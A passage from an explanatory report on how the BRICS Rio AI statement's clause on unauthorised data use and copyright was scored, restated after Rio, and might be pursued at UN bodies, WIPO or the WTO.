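If six of ten members keep a promise, three keep it partly and one ignores it, the average is +0.5, or 75%. If all ten keep it only partly, the score is 50%, which a casual reader could take to mean that half of them kept it.

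A high score also doesn't show that a summit changed anything, because a country gets the same +1 for something it would have done anyway. Easy promises raise the average too, since one meeting is enough to keep a promise to exchange views. Seven months is a short time to keep any promise that needs legislation. And a Russian state academy has an obvious interest in the success of a summit that Russia chaired, although its researchers used public sources, which makes their work easier to check.

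That study ended before the Rio summit, but its method can be applied to the copyright clause. Russia might get +1 because its Civil Code already requires consent, even if it has done nothing since July 2025. If only new action counted, Russia might get −1. India could get 0 for a committee's proposal, or less if the researchers counted the Delhi ruling against the government. These scores depend on what the researchers write down in the first step, and the phrase "appropriate protection" offers no guidance. The promise to promote the guidelines abroad would be much easier to score.

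### The clause after Rio

The foreign ministers met in New York on 26 September 2025, less than three months after the summit. In BRICS's *Joint Media Statement* (2025), they reaffirmed their commitment to implementing the decisions taken in Rio and named the AI statement among them. Their own paragraph on AI covers privacy, data protection, linguistic diversity and access to the resources developers need. It does not mention copyright, payment to creators or data extraction.

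In the same text, the ministers stressed the importance of "fair, equitable sharing of benefits" from genetic resources. Critics of data colonialism demand the same for data. For plants and microbes, governments can rely on the Nagoya Protocol of 2010, a treaty that lets a country require a foreign company to get permission before it collects samples and to agree on how to share the gains. No such treaty covers photographs or newspaper articles, and the ministers did not ask for one.

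India's AI Impact Summit, which was not a BRICS event, followed in New Delhi in February 2026. According to CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration*, more than 90 countries and international organisations endorsed the outcome. A copy published by an Indian embassy lists 89, including Saudi Arabia and every BRICS member except South Africa.

In their declaration, participants in the AI Impact Summit (2026) took note of several voluntary schemes on skills, energy use, security and scientific research. The closest to the Rio themes is a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, which promotes access to basic AI resources. The declaration does not mention copyright, remuneration or data extraction. The omission is weak evidence of what BRICS governments wanted, because the United States also endorsed the declaration, and the White House believes that training on copyrighted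 works is lawful. India would probably have lost that endorsement if the declaration had called for developers to pay.

The BRICS foreign ministers did not need outsiders' agreement when they met in May 2026. The AI paragraph in the chair's statement begins with the "immense opportunity" for economic growth, then covers safety, energy efficiency and trustworthy technology. In its last sentence, the ministers commit themselves to implementing the Rio AI statement. A separate paragraph covers AI's effects on work, including lost jobs and inequality. The ministers did not mention copyright, payment or data extraction, so the chair's statement includes the clause on unauthorised AI use of data only through its reference to the Rio statement.

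That commitment adds less than it seems to, because the leaders had already let each country decide how to apply the guidelines. A minister could truthfully claim to be implementing the statement by funding a multilingual dataset and doing nothing about copyright. But the commitment shows that the members had not abandoned the Rio text under a new chair.

Unlike their ministers in May, the leaders agreed on a joint declaration, adopting the 140-paragraph New Delhi Declaration by consensus on 12 September 2026. The opening of BRICS's *New Delhi Declaration* (2026) is about reforming international institutions and India's year as chair. People's Daily Online's *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi* (2026) reports only one sentence on AI from it, about the technology's "immense opportunities to stimulate economic growth and sustainable development for all". That sentence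 is nearly the same as the first sentence of the ministers' paragraph from May, so the drafters probably started from that text. They may also have kept its last sentence, on implementing the AI statement.

News summaries do not mention the leaders returning to copyright, remuneration or data extraction, but the leaders may have done so. The main Rio declaration covers copyright and AI training in a paragraph on intellectual property offices, far from the one on AI, and a reporter summarising the AI paragraph would have missed it.

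Much of the new activity on technology in 2026 concerned matters other than the unauthorised use of data. Chatham House's *The India–China reset will continue at the BRICS summit* (2026) describes an August declaration, the Chennai Consensus, that commits developing countries to joint research on emerging technologies. South Africa's president, Cyril Ramaphosa, proposed independent scientific evaluation of AI, and Xi Jinping offered open-source models. Independent evaluation could help an author if the evaluator were allowed to inspect training data, but it would not in itself get her paid.

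### Where members could take it next

In Rio, the leaders promised to seek a common position on two proposed UN bodies, which the General Assembly created on 26 August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who summarise the evidence without prescribing policy. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting for governments and others. Its first session is planned for Geneva in July 2026 and its second for New York in 2027. Neither body can make law. A BRICS delegation could use the Dialogue to argue that authors deserve payment, and might get that argument into the meeting's summary.

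The ten BRICS members and their ten partner countries have 20 of the 193 votes in the General Assembly, which is a good start for a resolution that appeals to other developing countries. In their September 2025 statement, the ministers cited a successful example, a 2024 resolution on building AI capacity that China sponsored. But capacity building is easier to win support for than copyright, because hardly any government objects to receiving help.

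WIPO is a more natural place to pursue the copyright clause. Its copyright committee can discuss the details that the leaders left out, and its members can turn a proposal into a treaty, as they did for genetic resources. Indonesia's proposed treaty on digital royalties would go much further than the clause, since it would be binding. But WIPO also works largely by consensus, and it has more than 190 member governments. One of them, the United States, opposes a duty to pay for works used in AI training.

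Even a treaty needs a way to settle disputes. World Trade Organization members can bring complaints about copyright under the TRIPS agreement, but the WTO's appeal body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States has blocked the appointment of new judges. A government that loses can still appeal and leave the case unresolved. The BRICS ministers have repeatedly called for the WTO to restore a binding system. If that happened, a member that thought another country's exception for AI training failed the three-step test could bring a case, and the first might well be against another BRICS member. Such a case would do more to define authors' rights than anything in the Rio AI statement.
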